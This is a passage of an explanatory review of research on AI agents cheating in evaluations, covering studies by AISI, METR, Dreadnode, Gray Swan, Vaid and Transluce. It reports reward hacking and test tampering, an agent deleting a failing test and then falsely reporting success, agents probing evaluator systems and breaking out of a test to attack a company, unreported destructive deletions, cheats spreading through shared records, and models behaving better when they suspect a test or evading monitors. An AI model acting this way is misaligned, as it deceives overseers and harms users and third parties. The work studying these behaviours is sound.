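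Not all of this cheating comes from goal errors. When AISI asked models about their actions afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said the action was allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. Misreading the scope is a perception error, and holding a false belief about it is a knowledge error. In other runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is much better evidence of a goal error. The published rates combine all of these cases.

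Cheating rates also give every cheating run the same weight, whether the model searched the web or tried to reach the evaluator's own systems. On a task that AISI had accidentally misconfigured so that nobody could solve it, one model tried so persistently to reach the institute's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

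The wording of the rules can matter more than the choice of model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks under three sets of instructions. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and said that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. That is nearly a fourfold difference, while the highest rate among AISI's five models is less than twice the lowest. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. Four cheated more often under stricter instructions, but each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so a small increase could be chance.

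### When cheating changes the capability score

Researchers comparing cheating with capability also need a measure of capability that cheating doesn't distort. METR usually reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

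In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The test result therefore depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) treated the cheating runs.

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
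| Successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But that may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill it never showed. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model.

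The choice of how to score cheating also affects any graph of cheating against capability. Counting it as failure lowers the capability scores of models that cheat often, so the graph understates any tendency for more capable models to cheat more. Counting it as success raises those models' scores, so the graph exaggerates the tendency.

GPT-5.6 Sol stood out in METR's tests but not in AISI's, where its rate was between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task, as well as on the model's own tendencies.

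### What makes a model break a rule

Because absolute rates depend heavily on the test, another AISI team measured how rates change when one feature of a situation changes. In *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 settings in which a model could do something the people it worked for would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

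They call six of the features strategic, because they affect what an AI pursuing its own ends would gain or risk by breaking a rule:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict it
- whether people will review its actions
- whether breaking the rule would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic features include instructions to behave well or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date.

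The study reports the effect of each feature as an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 50 percent chance has odds of 1 and a 90 percent chance has odds of 9. A feature with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, which would raise a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, 50 percent to 67 percent, and 90 percent to 95 percent.

Odds ratios make it easier to compare models that break rules at very different rates. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four percentage points. But the first model now breaks the rule five times as often, and the odds ratios of 5.2 and 1.2 reflect that. The statistical model multiplies the effects together:

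**Odds of breaking the rule = baseline odds × effect of feature 1 × … × effect of feature 12**

If a goal conflict doubles the odds of rule-breaking and a threat raises them by half, the two together triple them. This assumes that a threat has the same effect with or without a conflict, which may not be true.

To see how much of the behaviour the strategic features explain, Järviniemi and colleagues compared how well different sets of features predict it. Let *S* be the improvement in the prediction from the strategic features alone, *N* the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and *A* the improvement from all 12. Then:

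**Strategic share = (*S* − *N* + *A*) / 2*A***

With made-up values of 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share is 110/200, or 55 percent. The actual share was also slightly over half, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30 and 70 percent.

When the researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, the strategic features showed no clear trend in importance. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models break rules in a more calculating way. Whether breaking a rule would achieve anything had little effect on the models' behavior, though it should matter a great deal to a calculating agent. The researchers caution that the models may not have noticed this, because it was less obvious in the settings than threats or conflicts were.

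Of all the features, goal conflict had the effect that grew most consistently with capability. The effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and much of it came from one setting, in which a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Not sending the email counted as unsanctioned. When the user's wishes conflicted with the assistant's goal, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it. They may have been pursuing the assistant's goal, or they may have thought the disagreement was serious enough to justify checking, in which case at most they misjudged how much time there was.

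The capability groups also differ by company. All three of Meta's models are in the weakest group and all three of Google's are in the next one, while Anthropic made 7 of the 12 models in the two strongest groups and only one of the 11 in the others. A trend across the groups could therefore come from how Anthropic trains its models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that individual models varied substantially, and they don't regard their findings on capability as conclusive.

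Early versions of the settings typically produced no rule-breaking, so the researchers adjusted them until it appeared. They tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid favouring a particular result. The random selection makes the comparison between features fairer, but the adjustments make the settings less like ordinary work.

### Lower rates in the newest models

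In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how models behave on safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures cheating on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

Some of the table's rates come from Gray Swan's page, and the rest come from the tracker, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

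| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports. The four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent.

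Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, well below Opus 5's rate of 14.1 percent, though that rate is presumably just as uncertain. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer generation did better in both cases, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating. The differences between companies are larger. Grok 4.7 cheated about 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which supports AISI's view that training matters more than capability.

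Gray Swan, which runs the tracker, has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. The tracker also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Like the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, this could be a goal error, a judgement error or a knowledge error, depending on what the agent knew about the file.

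Before the tracker came out, Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. Rogero called some of the results on capability mixed, but concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. They could do so even while cheating less often.

### Learning from a teammate's cheat

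These rates come from tests of individual agents, but agents increasingly work in groups. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

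*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one test expecting a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

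Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put it in teams that shared a record of every agent's earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. 94 percent of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that could see only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. In a better-controlled experiment, Vaid wrote the records in advance and varied only how many accepted cheats they contained.

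| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example changed the behaviour of all three models. The much older gpt-4.1 was more susceptible to the example than gpt-5.6-terra but less inclined to cheat without one, so these results don't show a simple trend with capability either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which company's models cheat less may depend on the setting.

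One explanation for why an agent would copy something its instructions forbid is that the label changes what the agent believes about the rules. Agents often wrote that the team's record suggested the approach was acceptable. The 44 percent in the table also fits this explanation, because those agents had seen a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after seeing only that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. An agent that concludes from such evidence that the rule no longer applies has made a knowledge error.

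A belief that cheating was allowed can't explain all of the copying. When the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 percent of agents still cheated. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. These agents had little reason to think cheating was allowed. They had learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and their use of that method looks much more like a goal error.

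Warnings helped if they came early enough. When the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, a message from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 cases to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it didn't. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

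Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, each able to see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

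Agents that rarely cheat alone can still fail together if they share a record, much as Waymo's cars can because they share software. An operator who multiplies a solo cheating rate of 7 percent by the number of agents could therefore badly underestimate how many will cheat once one has succeeded.

### Reports from users

Outside tests, most of the evidence comes from people who complain about their agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from sites including GitHub and Hacker News, and uses a language model to give each one or more labels. The most common specific label is overeagerness, at 43.4 percent, followed by destructive actions, at 17.2 percent. About 79 percent of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe severe harm.

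A LessWrong essay with the same title describes the collection as more than three thousand examples of reward hacking. The website's labels support this only if the term covers almost any misbehaviour. Only 217 reports are labelled "reward hacking". Adding those labelled metric spoofing or test tampering brings the total to at most 349, or just under 10 percent.

The reports show that agents do such things in ordinary work and what kinds of damage users notice, so they are useful for deciding what to test. But they can't show how often agents misbehave or whether newer models are better, because nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble. People also tend to post about dramatic failures, and they can't report cheating they never discovered. The essay may be right that these problems will become more common and more severe unless developers fix them, but a count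 of complaints can't test that prediction.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Transluce, examined 8,600 complete, real coding sessions, whether or not anyone had complained about them. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, then said it had converted the tests as requested. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may not hold for other users.

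### Better aims or better recognition of tests

A model's cheating rate can fall because the model has become less inclined to cheat, or because it has become better at noticing tests and behaves well when it notices one. Let *r* be the fraction of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then:

**Measured rate = *r* × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − *r*) × rate when it doesn't**

Here are three invented models.

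| | Suspects a test | Cheats when it suspects one | Cheats when it doesn't | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% of runs | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Newer model that recognises more tests | 90% of runs | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Newer model with better aims | 20% of runs | 0.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Both newer models get the same score, but one cheats three times as often as the other in real work that doesn't look like a test.

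METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the recent Claude models most often remarked that they might be in a test. Goal conflicts raised the odds of such remarks by up to a factor of two, so the features meant to tempt a model can also reveal that it is being tested.

A model that suspects a test may behave better, but it may also cheat more freely if it thinks nothing real is at stake, as some agents may have done in the vending simulations. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of rule-breaking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, after an incident during testing in August 2026, AISI's researchers could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had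 believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Cheating may also become harder to detect. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. If two models each cheat in 10 percent of runs, but a monitor catches 90 percent of one model's cheating and 40 percent of the other's, their measured rates would be 9 and 4 percent. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems too. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

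Models would have to be very good at recognising tests for that alone to explain the lowest cheating rates. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 10 percent of the runs it took for real work, and never when it suspected a test, it would need to suspect a test in 92 percent of Gray Swan's runs to get its cheating rate down to 0.8 percent. A strong model might manage that, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of their runs on the same scenarios, so they either recognised far fewer tests or cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in both Gray Swan's tests and Vaid's, which differ considerably. However, Vaid's problems come from a published benchmark, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar ones. Better training probably explains at least part of the decline, but nobody can yet say how much.

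Logs of ordinary work would help settle the question, because a model doing such work has less reason to suspect a test. Researchers could apply Zhang's method to successive models from the same company, using similar tasks and the same monitor, and have people check a sample of the sessions the monitor didn't flag. If Opus 5.5 also cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5 in real sessions, recognizing tests can't be the main reason for its lower score.
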